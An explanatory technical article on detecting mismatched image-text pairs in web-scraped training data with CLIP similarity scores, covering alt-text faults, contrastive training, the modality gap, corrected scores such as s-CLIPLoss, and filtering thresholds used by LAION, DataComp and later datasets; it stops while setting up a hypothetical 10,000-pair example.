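# Detecting mismatched image-text pairs in web-scraped training data with cross-modal similarity scores

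## Web-scraped image-text pairs and how they go wrong

Cross-modal similarity scoring is a method for finding bad examples in the training data of models that connect images with language. These models learn from image-text pairs, each consisting of an image and the text that appeared with it on the web. Often some or all of the text does not describe the image, which makes the pair mismatched. To check a pair, dataset builders usually use a model that converts the image and the text into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings. The model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or one of its many descendants. If the two embeddings are far apart, the pair gets a low similarity score, and the dataset builders can drop it or handle it in some other way. The method is called "cross-modal" because it compares two kinds of data, in this case images and text.

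Image-text datasets are too large for any team to read, so people need an automatic check. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and later datasets contain billions.

### From web page to training pair

Most pairs begin in a web crawl, a bulk copy of web pages made by a program that follows links. The best-known public crawl comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe turning these snapshots into the largest public dataset of its time. They searched each page's code for image tags, the HTML that places pictures on a page, and kept the images whose tags included alt-text, none of which was written to train a model. They then sorted the texts by language, downloaded the images, and removed pairs with fewer than five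 characters of text or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes. A final filter based on CLIP scores cut some 50 billion images to just under 6 billion pairs.

Screen readers speak alt-text aloud to blind users, browsers show it when an image fails to load, and search engines use it to index the page. A site owner who wants search traffic has a reason to fill the field with keywords, and one who has no use for the field may leave whatever the publishing software put there. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) point out in *Conceptual Captions* that nothing forces alt-text to be a good description. They had to discard search keywords and hashtags, and trim stock phrases such as "click to enlarge picture".

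Some web-scraped alt-texts do not describe their images at all. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, list "1920x1080", "alt_img" and "cristina" among alt-texts that many images shared. Schuhmann and colleagues found product tags and search keywords in the part of their data where software could not identify a language. *Concadia* (2021), a dataset of Wikipedia images, excluded alt-texts that consisted of a file name, the words "alt text", or a pointer such as "refer to caption", which is useless once a crawler has separated the image from the caption below it. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages, notes that alt-text may also stay in English on a page in another language.

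WebAIM (2019), an organisation that studies web accessibility, examined a million home pages containing 36.7 million images. A third of the images (33.6%) had no alt-text, so they never become pairs. Of the images with alt-text, 16.8% had text that was questionable ("image", "blank", a file name) or that repeated nearby text. Repeated text is a nuisance for blind readers but may still match the image, so the figure is only a rough guide to mismatches in training data. Websites can fix some of these problems. Wagtail, a system for managing website content, added tools for writing alt-text, and the share of managed images on Wagtail sites with a likely file name as alt-text fell from 29.9% to 13.7% between 2024 and 2026. Datasets built on older crawls still contain the alt-text from the time of the crawl.

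### The kinds of mismatch

The most obvious fault is text unrelated to the image. For example, a photograph of a bicycle leaning on a fence might have the alt-text "Free delivery on orders over £50". Keywords, file names and boilerplate usually have this fault, although a file name can happen to describe the image. Jia and colleagues give an example from their own data, "file london barge race 2 jpg", which is badly formatted but probably accurate.

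Partly wrong text is harder to catch. If a photo shows two children flying a red kite on a beach and the text reads "two children flying a blue kite on a beach", nearly every word fits. *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Meta Similarity Correction* (2023) reports a real case in which a man is covering his ears and the caption says he is using a mobile phone. A person glancing at the picture could easily make the same mistake.

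Other text is true but can't be confirmed from the image, such as "The house where my grandmother was born in 1931" beside a picture of a white farmhouse. Names, places and dates cause this constantly. Google AI's *Creating Conceptual Captions* identifies two difficulties with names. Some can't be worked out from the pixels, and even when they can, it is hard for a model to learn fine-grained identification and sentence-writing at once. When Sharma and colleagues trained a captioning model on otherwise clean alt-text with the names left in, it captioned a photograph of the singer Jimmy Barnes on stage in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. The model had apparently learned that pictures of singers go with famous names. Whether such text counts as a fault depends partly on what the model is for, since a model that should recognise the Eiffel Tower needs pairs that name it.

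Finally, the text may only repeat words printed in the image, as when a photo of a mug with the slogan "World's Best Dad" has that slogan as its alt-text. The text isn't false, but a model can match it to the image by reading the letters, without learning anything about mugs. The same shortcut inflates similarity scores.

### What a mismatched pair teaches

CLIP and its relatives learn by contrast, from which pairs belong together and which do not. Jia and colleagues give the procedure for ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP:

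1. Draw a batch of pairs at random. ALIGN's batches held 16,384.
2. Run every image through an image encoder and every text through a text encoder. These are two separate neural networks, and both produce embeddings of the same length.
3. Compare every image with every text, which for ALIGN makes about 268 million comparisons per batch.
4. Adjust both encoders so that each image moves closer to its own text and away from all the other texts in the batch, and each text likewise with the images.

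The whole scheme rests on an assumption in step 4, that the text a web page attached to an image is the right one and that the other 16,383 are wrong. No one checks this during training. For the image side, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ]

Here N is the number of pairs in the batch, xᵢ is the embedding of image i, yⱼ is the embedding of text j, and xᵢ·yⱼ is larger the closer the two are. The temperature σ sets how sharply the formula distinguishes close pairs from distant ones. We can read the fraction in the brackets as the probability the model assigns to image i matching its own text, out of all the texts in the batch. A second formula does the same for matching each text to its image, and training minimises the sum of the two.

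Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that image i belongs with text j. Differentiating the formula shows that, up to a constant factor, training pulls image i toward its own text with strength 1 − pᵢᵢ and pushes it away from every other text j with strength pᵢⱼ.

In an invented batch of three pairs, one image shows a dog on a beach, but its alt-text is "summer sale now on". The other two texts, which belong to other images, are "a brown dog running on sand" and "a red tractor". If the dog picture's similarities to the three texts are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.12, a temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.77 and 0.13. Training then pulls the picture toward the sale slogan with strength 0.90. It pushes the picture away from the tractor text with strength 0.13, and away from the dog sentence, the only text that fits the picture, with strength 0.77.

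A correct pair that the model already fits well has a probability near 1 and contributes almost nothing to the weight updates. A mismatched pair keeps a low probability unless the model memorises it, so it continues to affect the updates at nearly full strength. A single mismatched pair can therefore influence training more than a single correct one.

Models can still learn from very noisy pairs. ALIGN trained on 1.8 billion barely cleaned pairs and reached 76.4% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows, without using any of ImageNet's training images. Jia and colleagues concluded that scale can make up for noise. Scale probably helps because the wrong texts attached to dog pictures have little in common, while the right ones are similar, so the errors largely cancel over millions of examples. This explanation works fairly well for unrelated text, but less well for errors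 that follow a consistent pattern, such as concert photographs that always come with a celebrity's name. *BLIP* (2022), which introduced a model for both understanding and captioning images, argued that web alt-text is a poor signal for learning how pictures and words relate, and added a trained filter to remove bad texts.

### Cleaning by rule

Before CLIP, dataset builders cleaned their image-text pairs with hand-written rules. The most elaborate set of rules produced Conceptual Captions, which Google released in 2018. Sharma and colleagues started from over 5 billion images on about a billion English web pages. Rules about the image alone (file format, size, shape, pornography) removed more than 65% of the candidates.

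Rules about the text alone were far stricter and passed only about 3% of the candidates that reached them. A text had to contain a noun, a preposition and a determiner such as "the". Its first word had to be capitalized, and every word had to appear in a vocabulary drawn from English Wikipedia. "Ferrari dice" failed because it had no preposition or determiner, even though it may have described the photograph well.

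The next rule was the only one that compared the image with the text. An image classifier with a vocabulary on the order of 100,000 labels typically assigned each image between 5 and 20 of them, and the pipeline dropped the pair if no word in the text matched any of the assigned labels. This removed around 60% of the remaining candidates, including an image with the alt-text "The meaning of life".

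Google rewrote text that was true but described things not visible in the image. Software replaced names with general terms, so that "Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart" became "actors", and deleted dates and locations. This step removed around 20% of the pairs because too little sensible text remained. The last step kept only pairs whose concepts each appeared more than 100 times, which excluded baguettes and funnels. About 3.3 million pairs remained. In *Conceptual Captions*, Google's announcement of the dataset, Sharma and Soricut (2018) put the rejection rate at 99.94% and said that looser settings could yield ten times as many examples at lower precision.

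Others soon made the same trade. *Conceptual 12M* (2021) kept the rule about overlap between labels and words, loosened the rest, and ended with 12.4 million pairs. Jia and colleagues went much further for ALIGN. Their text rules dropped alt-text if more than ten images shared it, if it had fewer than three or more than twenty words, or if it contained very rare words. These rules remove "alt_img" but miss "thumbnail for version as of 21", which appeared in a small random sample of pairs from the finished dataset.

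Rules that check only the text cannot show whether a well-formed sentence matches its image. The overlap rule compares the text with the image, but a single shared word is enough to pass, and a correct text fails if the classifier has no label for its subject. Comparing embeddings uses the whole text and needs no fixed list of labels. The older rules are still used alongside it because they take little compute. *Chitrakshara* still removes images with "default" or "placeholder" in the file name, and the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a model that generates images, describes a pipeline that uses both simple rules and cross-modal checks.

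### How common mismatches are

Research papers often give the share of mismatched pairs in Conceptual Captions as 3% to 20%, and *PCSR* (2025) repeats the range. It probably comes from a human check by Sharma and colleagues, in which three raters judged each of about 4,000 captions. At least one rater called the caption good in 96.9% of cases, at least two did in 90.3%, and all three did in 78.5%. The mismatch rate is therefore 3.1% if a caption needs one rater's approval, 9.7% if it needs two, and 21.5% if it needs all three, so the range seems to reflect how many raters must approve a caption for it to count as matched.

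Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured misalignment in several datasets the same way. They searched each caption for 4,029 concepts and used an image-tagging model to detect the same concepts in each image. A pair counted as misaligned if its caption and image had no concept in common. They then checked 200 random pairs from each of four datasets by hand, marking a pair as misaligned when the caption was irrelevant to the image.

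| Dataset | Automatic estimate | Hand check of 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions) | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M (Conceptual 12M) | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M (Flickr photographs) | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-400M (Common Crawl) | 5.3% | 7.0% |

With a sample of only two hundred pairs, the 18% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the hand check is too small to show whether CC-12M is cleaner than CC-3M. The rate it found for CC-3M is still well above the 9.7% from Google's raters, though they answered a different question about a different sample. The high rate for Flickr is more certain. Udandarao and colleagues attribute it to Flickr users writing captions that give background information about a photograph more often than they describe its content.

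LAION-400M looks cleanest because its pairs had already passed a CLIP filter, so its 7% doesn't indicate the rate in raw alt-text. Both measures are also lenient. The caption that gives the wrong colour for the children's kite would pass either one, since it is relevant and shares several concepts with the picture. The percentages in the table therefore mostly reflect unrelated text. The share of captions with some detail wrong must be higher, but neither method measures how much higher.

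## How the similarity score is computed and what its values mean

The CLIP filter that cleaned LAION-400M scored each image-text pair by the cosine of the angle between the image embedding and the text embedding. This score takes little compute but is easy to misread, because good pairs usually score around 0.3 out of a maximum of 1, and the same score can mean different things for different captions.

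### From a pair to a score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which comes in several sizes. The steps below follow the paper's description of ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions.

1. Resize the image to 224 by 224 pixels and divide it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. Fine detail disappears here, which hurts the score's accuracy on small objects.
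2. Run the patches through the image encoder, then project the result to a list of 512 numbers.
3. Put the text in lower case and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. The text encoder accepts at most 76 of them. Its output at the end-of-text marker stands for the whole text, and a second projection turns this into another 512 numbers.
4. Divide each list by its length, so that both embeddings have length 1.
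5. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This sum is the dot product.

Steps 4 and 5 together give the cosine similarity of an image embedding x and a text embedding y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

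Suppose each embedding had three numbers instead of 512, and the image embedding were (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the text embedding (0.3, 0.1, 0.95). The dot product is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.30. Both lengths are almost exactly 1, so the cosine is also about 0.30, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The largest number in the text embedding adds nothing to the dot product because the image embedding has a zero in that position.

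The model embeds the image and the text separately, and only the last step compares them. Dataset builders can therefore embed every image and text once, store the embeddings and compare them later in any combination. But a single list of numbers has to represent each whole image or text, and individual words are never compared with parts of the image.

### CLIPScore and the range of real scores

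The best-known version of the score comes from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*. They wanted to grade machine-written captions without needing human captions for comparison, and defined

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(x, y), 0)

The pair in the example would get 0.75. Hessel and colleagues also put "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. They could score about 4,000 pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card.

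"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" plots raw cosines for four collections of captioned images, including alt-text from Twitter. In all four, the values ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, with no negative ones. The factor of 2.5 was chosen to stretch this range to about 0 to 1, although the formula allows values up to 2.5. Cosines between two texts were much higher. Many text pairs in the Twitter collection reached 1.0 because users often paste the tweet into the alt-text field. None of the four collections is a raw web crawl, so they are only a rough guide to the spread of scores in unfiltered training data.

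Rescaling doesn't change the order of pairs with positive scores, so it doesn't affect a filter that keeps the highest-scoring ones. But it makes published numbers confusing, because papers on data filtering often call the plain cosine "CLIPScore". A cosine of 0.3 is typical of a good pair, while a rescaled score of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.12. Hessel and colleagues warn that their scaling factor fits only ViT-B/32 and that larger CLIP models may produce a different range.

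### Why good pairs score near 0.3

CLIP's image embeddings lie in one region and its text embeddings in another, so even matched pairs score below 1, the score they would get if each image and its caption had the same embedding. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They took 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions written by people, and averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately. The two averages were 0.82 apart, a large distance when every embedding has length 1.

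The squared distance between two embeddings x and y of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(x, y). Because the gap is 0.82, the average squared distance between images and their own captions is at least 0.82², or about 0.67, so the average score of matched pairs is at most about 0.66. Real scores are well below that, so the gap explains only part of why they are below 1.

Some of the gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network's outputs all fall within a narrow cone. Pairs of embeddings from one untrained image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random starting weights have different cones, so images and texts start out apart. Training then preserves the gap, and can also create one. When Liang and colleagues reduced the initial distance to 0.04, training on MS-COCO widened it to 0.75.

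Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and removed the difference between images and text by training both on pictures of handwritten digits. A gap of 0.75 still appeared at a temperature of 0.01, but the gap was only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without any of the previously suspected causes, still found a gap at the end of training, and attributed it to contrastive training itself.

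Mager and colleagues explain the effect by how mistakes are penalized. At a low temperature, the penalty for ranking a wrong text first is roughly its lead in score over the correct text divided by the temperature, so even a small lead brings a large penalty. A model that can't rank every pair correctly can reduce the penalty by moving all its scores closer to their average, which doesn't change the ranking. Matched pairs then score well below 1 and unmatched pairs well above 0.

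Mismatched training data may contribute to the gap between image and text embeddings. In a simulation with six pairs, Liang and colleagues placed two images closer to each other's texts than to their own. At low temperature, the loss was then lower with a gap than without one, but this was no longer true once they corrected the two pairs. They did not establish how much mismatches in real data contribute.

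It might seem that closing the gap would give a better score, but the evidence is mixed. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO in several ways, including one in which the model also had to tell images from other images and texts from other texts:

| Training method | Distance between averages | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, temperature near 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
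| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| With 1% same-type comparisons | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |

Raising the temperature closed the gap but ruined the model's ability to tell similar things apart. The third method nearly closed the gap without this loss, so a good model doesn't need a large gap. Shifting the embeddings of an already trained model is less promising. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the average image and text embeddings steadily closer together on ten image classification datasets, and accuracy eventually fell.

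### Only differences count in training

The training formula in the previous section turns the similarities between one image and all the texts in a batch into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves those probabilities unchanged. For training, a correct text at 0.30 with a rival at 0.25 is therefore as good as one at 0.90 with a rival at 0.85.

CLIP divides each cosine similarity by a temperature, which determines how strongly a difference in similarity between two texts favours the higher-scoring one. The temperature starts at 0.07 and falls during training to its minimum allowed value of 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies every cosine by 100, so a difference of 0.05 becomes 5, and the odds in favour of the higher-scoring text are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. At the starting temperature, the same difference would give odds of only about 2 to 1.

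CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct text and 32,767 incorrect ones. If the incorrect texts all had the same score, a correct text scoring 0.10 higher would get a probability of about 40%, and one scoring 0.15 higher would get 99%. A larger lead would barely reduce the loss, so training does little to push the scores of matched pairs any higher. Consistent with this, *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) found that on MS-COCO, models trained at a temperature of 0.01 separated matched from unmatched pairs by smaller margins than models trained at 0.07.

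Odds of 148 to 1 compare a text with only one rival, and the probabilities for a batch add up to 1 even if every text in it is wrong, so such odds don't make a match almost certain. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue in *MODEST-ALIGN* (2025) that training also makes models overconfident about half-correct pairs, because it treats every pair as correct.

### What the score estimates

In theory, the score estimates how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived this result for InfoNCE, the type of loss that CLIP uses. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write it for CLIP as

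p(text | image) / p(text) = exp(a·s) / Z(image)

In the equation p(text | image) / p(text) = exp(a·s) / Z(image), p(text) is the probability of drawing the text at random from the training data, and p(text | image) is its probability given the image. The cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings is s, and a is about 100 and equals 1 divided by the temperature. Z(image) is the average of exp(a·s) over all texts for that image. Similarly, p(image | text) / p(image) = exp(a·s) / Z(text), where Z(text) is the average of exp(a·s) over all images for that text.

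The left sides of the two equations are the same number, which we can call r. If r is 1, the image and the text have nothing to do with each other. If r is 1,000, the text is a thousand times likelier to turn up with this image than with a random one. Solving the first equation for the score gives

s = (log r + log Z(image)) / a

When a is 100, a tenfold increase in r adds only 0.023 to the score, so small differences in cosine can matter a lot.

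This ratio measures association, and a text can be strongly associated with an image without describing it. If "add to basket" often accompanies photographs of shoes on a white background, r is high for that pair, and a well-trained model should give it a high score. A CLIP filter is therefore better at catching text that is unusual for its image than useless text that often accompanies such images.

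The theory also assumes a perfect fit. Both equations can hold for every pair only if Z(image) and Z(text) all equal the same constant, and in real models they vary. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that ordinary InfoNCE training isn't a valid way to measure how much two kinds of data reveal about each other. Adding an extra class to the training task made the ratio estimates consistent. The better estimates did not improve the models' performance on later tasks, so a score can be useful for ranking without being an accurate estimate of r.

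### Why scores are hard to compare

CLIP's training loss compares different texts for the same image and different images for the same text. A filter ranks pairs that share neither an image nor a text, which the loss does not directly compare.

Even a perfect model would give different scores to equally correct captions. Suppose one caption fits a tenth of all images equally well and another fits one image in a million. For the images they fit, r is 10 for the first and 1,000,000 for the second. With the same Z, their scores differ by 0.115, more than a quarter of the range that Hessel and colleagues observed. A single threshold could therefore reject the correct caption "a dog" and keep a detailed caption that contains a mistake.

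Real models also make the opposite error. A text with a high Z(text) gets a good score with almost any image, whether or not it describes that image. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this with texts containing "image" or "photo". Images can have the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, a plain picture of an adapter ring matches words such as "white", "empty" and "circle". Training only partly discourages such scores. If a text's score rises by the same amount for every image, the half of the loss for matching each text to an image doesn't change. The other half penalises the text only when it competes with the correct text for some image.

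Uchiyama and colleagues measured how far each MS-COCO caption narrows down the choice of image. Captions about a sign reading "Princess Parking Only" were among the most specific, with a value of 8.52, equivalent to singling out one image in 5,000. The caption "There is no image here to provide a caption for", left by an annotator whose picture had failed to load, was near the bottom with a value of about 1.8, equivalent to singling out one image in six.

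Scores from different models are even harder to compare, because each model has its own temperature, gap and values of Z. DFN-P, a CLIP-style model built for filtering data, finished training at a temperature of 0.07. A lead of 0.05 means odds of 2 to 1 in that model and 148 to 1 in OpenAI's CLIP.

The caption's language affects r because r describes the training data. OpenAI collected CLIP's pairs with 500,000 search queries based largely on the English Wikipedia, so the model had far less opportunity to learn which images go with Tamil captions. A Tamil caption may therefore score low even when it matches its image. A multilingual model does not entirely remove the effect of language. If Japanese text mostly accompanies photographs taken in Japan, writing a caption in Japanese raises r for a photograph of a Tokyo street, whatever the caption means.

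### Comparing each pair with a batch

Wang and colleagues correct for texts and images that match everything by subtracting what a pair's image and text score with other partners. Their measure, which they call s-CLIPLoss, is the training loss of an already trained CLIP model, multiplied by the temperature:

s-CLIPLoss(i) = −sᵢᵢ + (τ/2) [ log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

Here sᵢᵢ is the cosine of pair i, sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and text j, and τ is the temperature. The first sum runs over all the texts in a random batch and the second over all the images. Up to a constant, the two sums estimate Z(image) and Z(text), so the formula removes the terms that distort the plain cosine. Lower values indicate a better match. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.01 and batches of 32,768, and average the result over ten random batches.

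Suppose a pair with the text "photo image" has a cosine of 0.30, but its image and text also score 0.25 with every other text and image in the batch. Its s-CLIPLoss is about 0.054. A second pair, a football match with a detailed caption, has a cosine of 0.28 but scores 0.12 with everything else, so its s-CLIPLoss is almost 0. Because a lower s-CLIPLoss is better, the second pair ranks higher on that measure despite its lower cosine.

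Wang and colleagues measured the benefit with DataComp, a benchmark that holds the data pool, model and training recipe fixed. They filtered about 110 million web pairs with each score and trained a new model on the pairs that remained. A model trained without filtering reached 17.3% on ImageNet and averaged 25.6% over 38 tasks.

| Scoring model | Retained fraction | ImageNet, plain cosine | ImageNet, corrected | 38-task average, plain cosine | 38-task average, corrected |
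|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 20% | 25.4% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 30% | 26.4% | 27.9% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 30% | 27.6% | 28.8% | 33.2% | 33.6% |
| DFN-P | 17.5% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Most of the improvement over unfiltered data comes from the plain cosine. The correction adds a point or two but takes little extra compute. Computing the correction and a second filter took about 5 hours on one graphics processor, after the embeddings had taken roughly 50 hours to produce.

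The gain on ImageNet is more robust than the gain on the 38-task average. With ViT-B/32 and 30% of the pairs retained, Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations of temperature and batch size. Seven beat the plain cosine on ImageNet, but only the combination they adopted also beat it on the average. At a temperature of 0.001, ImageNet accuracy fell to 16.0%, worse than with no filtering. These results measure how useful the selected pairs are for training, so they don't show directly that the corrected score finds more mismatches.

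Specificity alone is also a weak filter. On a smaller DataComp pool, Uchiyama and colleagues kept the quarter of pairs whose texts most narrowed the choice of image, without checking whether each text matched its own image. The resulting model reached 3.0% on ImageNet, compared with 2.5% for unfiltered data and 5.1% for filtering by plain cosine similarity.

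## Turning scores into a filter

To turn similarity scores into a filter, dataset builders choose a cutoff in one of two ways. With a fixed threshold, they drop every pair that scores below a chosen number, such as 0.28. With a retained fraction, they keep a chosen percentage of the pairs, such as the top 30% by score.

On one dataset scored by one model, a fixed threshold and a fixed retained fraction are interchangeable, because every threshold keeps some fraction of the pairs. They give different results when the data or the scoring model changes. A fixed threshold keeps more pairs from a clean crawl than from a dirty one, which is usually what people want, but it works only if a score of 0.28 means the same thing in both. A retained fraction depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. But a rule that keeps the top 30% will keep many mismatched pairs from a crawl in which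 hardly any pairs match, and discard many good pairs from a crawl in which nearly all of them do.

A threshold is also easier to use because a program can apply it to each pair during download. Keeping a set fraction of the pairs requires first scoring the whole pool or a large random sample of it.

### LAION's thresholds

The fixed threshold became common practice through LAION, a non-profit whose unpaid contributors build open datasets. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe its first large release in *LAION-400M*. After basic cleaning, they dropped every pair with a CLIP score below 0.3, which left about 413 million pairs. They chose 0.3 by looking at examples and gave no error rate for it.

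Schuhmann and colleagues filtered LAION-5B between September 2021 and January 2022. They lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text, which they still scored with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. All other text had to reach 0.26 on a multilingual version of CLIP. This step removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates, leaving 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. OpenAI released larger CLIP models during the work, but the team kept ViT-B/32 for consistency.

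The 0.26 threshold isn't necessarily more lenient than 0.28, since the scores come from different models. LAION published the score of every pair in the dataset, so anyone can apply a stricter threshold. Applying a looser one would require going back to Common Crawl, because LAION did not save the raw data. The dataset's datasheet calls cosine similarity a "useful but imperfect heuristic" for deciding what to include.

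### Testing filters by training on the result

Looking at examples can show whether a threshold removes bad pairs, but not whether the remaining pairs train a better model. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to measure that. Its data pool, CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion pairs collected from Common Crawl without any CLIP filtering. Participants choose which pairs to keep, and a model trained on those pairs is then tested on 38 tasks. The benchmark has four sizes, with pools from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs and training runs from 4 to 40,000 GPU hours.

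DataComp fixes the length of training but not the size of the filtered dataset. At the largest scale, every model trains on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats. Training on the whole pool uses each pair once, while training on a quarter of it uses each pair four times. The benchmark therefore tests whether repeating better pairs is more useful than adding worse ones.

| Filter | Pairs kept from 12.8 billion | ImageNet | 38-task average | ImageNet with the 128-million pool |
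|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% | 17.6% |
| LAION's rule: English, at least 0.28 | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% | 23.0% |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% | 27.3% |
| Top 30%, and image resembles ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% | 29.7% |

Keeping the top 30% improved ImageNet accuracy by 9.7 points with the 128-million-pair pool but only 4.1 points with the largest pool.

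The combined filter in the last row adds a test of the image alone. Gadre and colleagues removed non-English and very short texts, sorted the images into 100,000 groups by their embeddings, and kept only the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures. A model trained on the resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, beat OpenAI's CLIP of the same size by 3.7 points on ImageNet with the same compute. Some of that gain must come from selecting images similar to ImageNet's rather than from removing mismatched pairs. Averaged over all 38 tasks, the combined filter beat the top-30% filter by 1.3 points at the largest size and tied with it on the 128-million pool.

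LAION's rule may do poorly in the table because of its English requirement rather than its threshold. In the 1.28-billion pool, keeping the top 30% of pairs by ViT-B/32 score set the threshold at 0.281, almost exactly LAION's, and gave 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Also requiring English text cut the dataset from 384 million pairs to 130 million and accuracy to 55.3%. The English requirement helped with retrieval, which mostly means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. At the largest size, LAION's rule had the best retrieval score of the four filters.

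The same 1.28-billion pool shows what happens as the filter gets stricter:

| Pairs kept, by ViT-B/32 score | ImageNet | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| Top 50% | 54.6% | 50.5% |
| Top 40% | 56.0% | 51.1% |
| Top 30% | 57.8% | 52.7% |
| Top 20% | 57.8% | 51.5% |
| Top 10% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| Random 10% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

A model trained on a random tenth of the pool scored only about three points lower on ImageNet than one trained on the whole pool. At this length of training, discarding good pairs does little harm because the crawl has plenty more, which helps explain why such strict filters work.

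The best fraction also depends on how long the model trains. On the smallest pool, a model trained on the top 30% of pairs scored 4.5% on ImageNet, against 2.5% with no filter. When Gadre and colleagues trained ten times longer, the top 30% scored 9.6%, slightly below the unfiltered pool's 10.2%, and the top 50% did better than both at 10.6%. By then the model had seen each pair in the top 30% about 33 times, so new pairs probably helped more than further repeats. The cleanliness of the pool also matters. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) kept 70% of Conceptual Captions, which Google had already cleaned by rule.

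### Thresholds in recent datasets

Published thresholds from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models, gives a minimum score of 0.3 for caption data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Yuan-TecSwin*, dropped pairs that scored below 0.20 with a multilingual CLIP model when preparing 1.5 billion pairs for an image generator. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives "CLIP score > 0.9" as an example of its rule. For a Chinese dataset of about 100 million pairs, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *DanQing*, kept pairs that scored between 1.06 and 1.24 with a Chinese CLIP model.

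A cosine can't exceed 1, so DanQing's scores must be on another scale. Keye-VL's probably are too, since cosines from OpenAI's CLIP rarely pass 0.4. If Keye-VL's 0.9 is a rescaled CLIPScore, which is the cosine multiplied by 2.5, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.36. Only about 3% of CommonPool pairs score that high with ViT-B/32.

DanQing also sets an upper limit on scores, because the highest-scoring images often consisted mainly of printed text. Gadre and colleagues had removed the top 1%, 2% or 5% of the pool before keeping the rest of the top 30%. This made little difference with the 128-million pool, where ImageNet accuracy stayed between 28.1% and 28.8%, compared with 28.5% without the upper limit.

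Choosing a threshold can also amount to choosing what fraction of the data to keep. *GME* (2024), which introduced a search model for text and images, used a threshold of 0.2 because it was the median score of the collected images. This removed about half of them, and using the median of another collection would have given a different threshold.

Some recent datasets don't use a threshold. *TuringViT* (2026) gives each image several candidate captions and selects the best one by combining a relative score based on s-CLIPLoss with a measure of how informative the text is. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reduced 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million by checking image quality, safety and duplication, then used models to write new captions. But 46.3 million of its images came from LAION's English set, so they had already passed the 0.28 threshold with their original text.

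### An illustrative pool of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a hypothetical pool contains 6,000 matched pairs and 4,000 mismatched ones. The matched pairs' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the mismatched pairs' scores follow another with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

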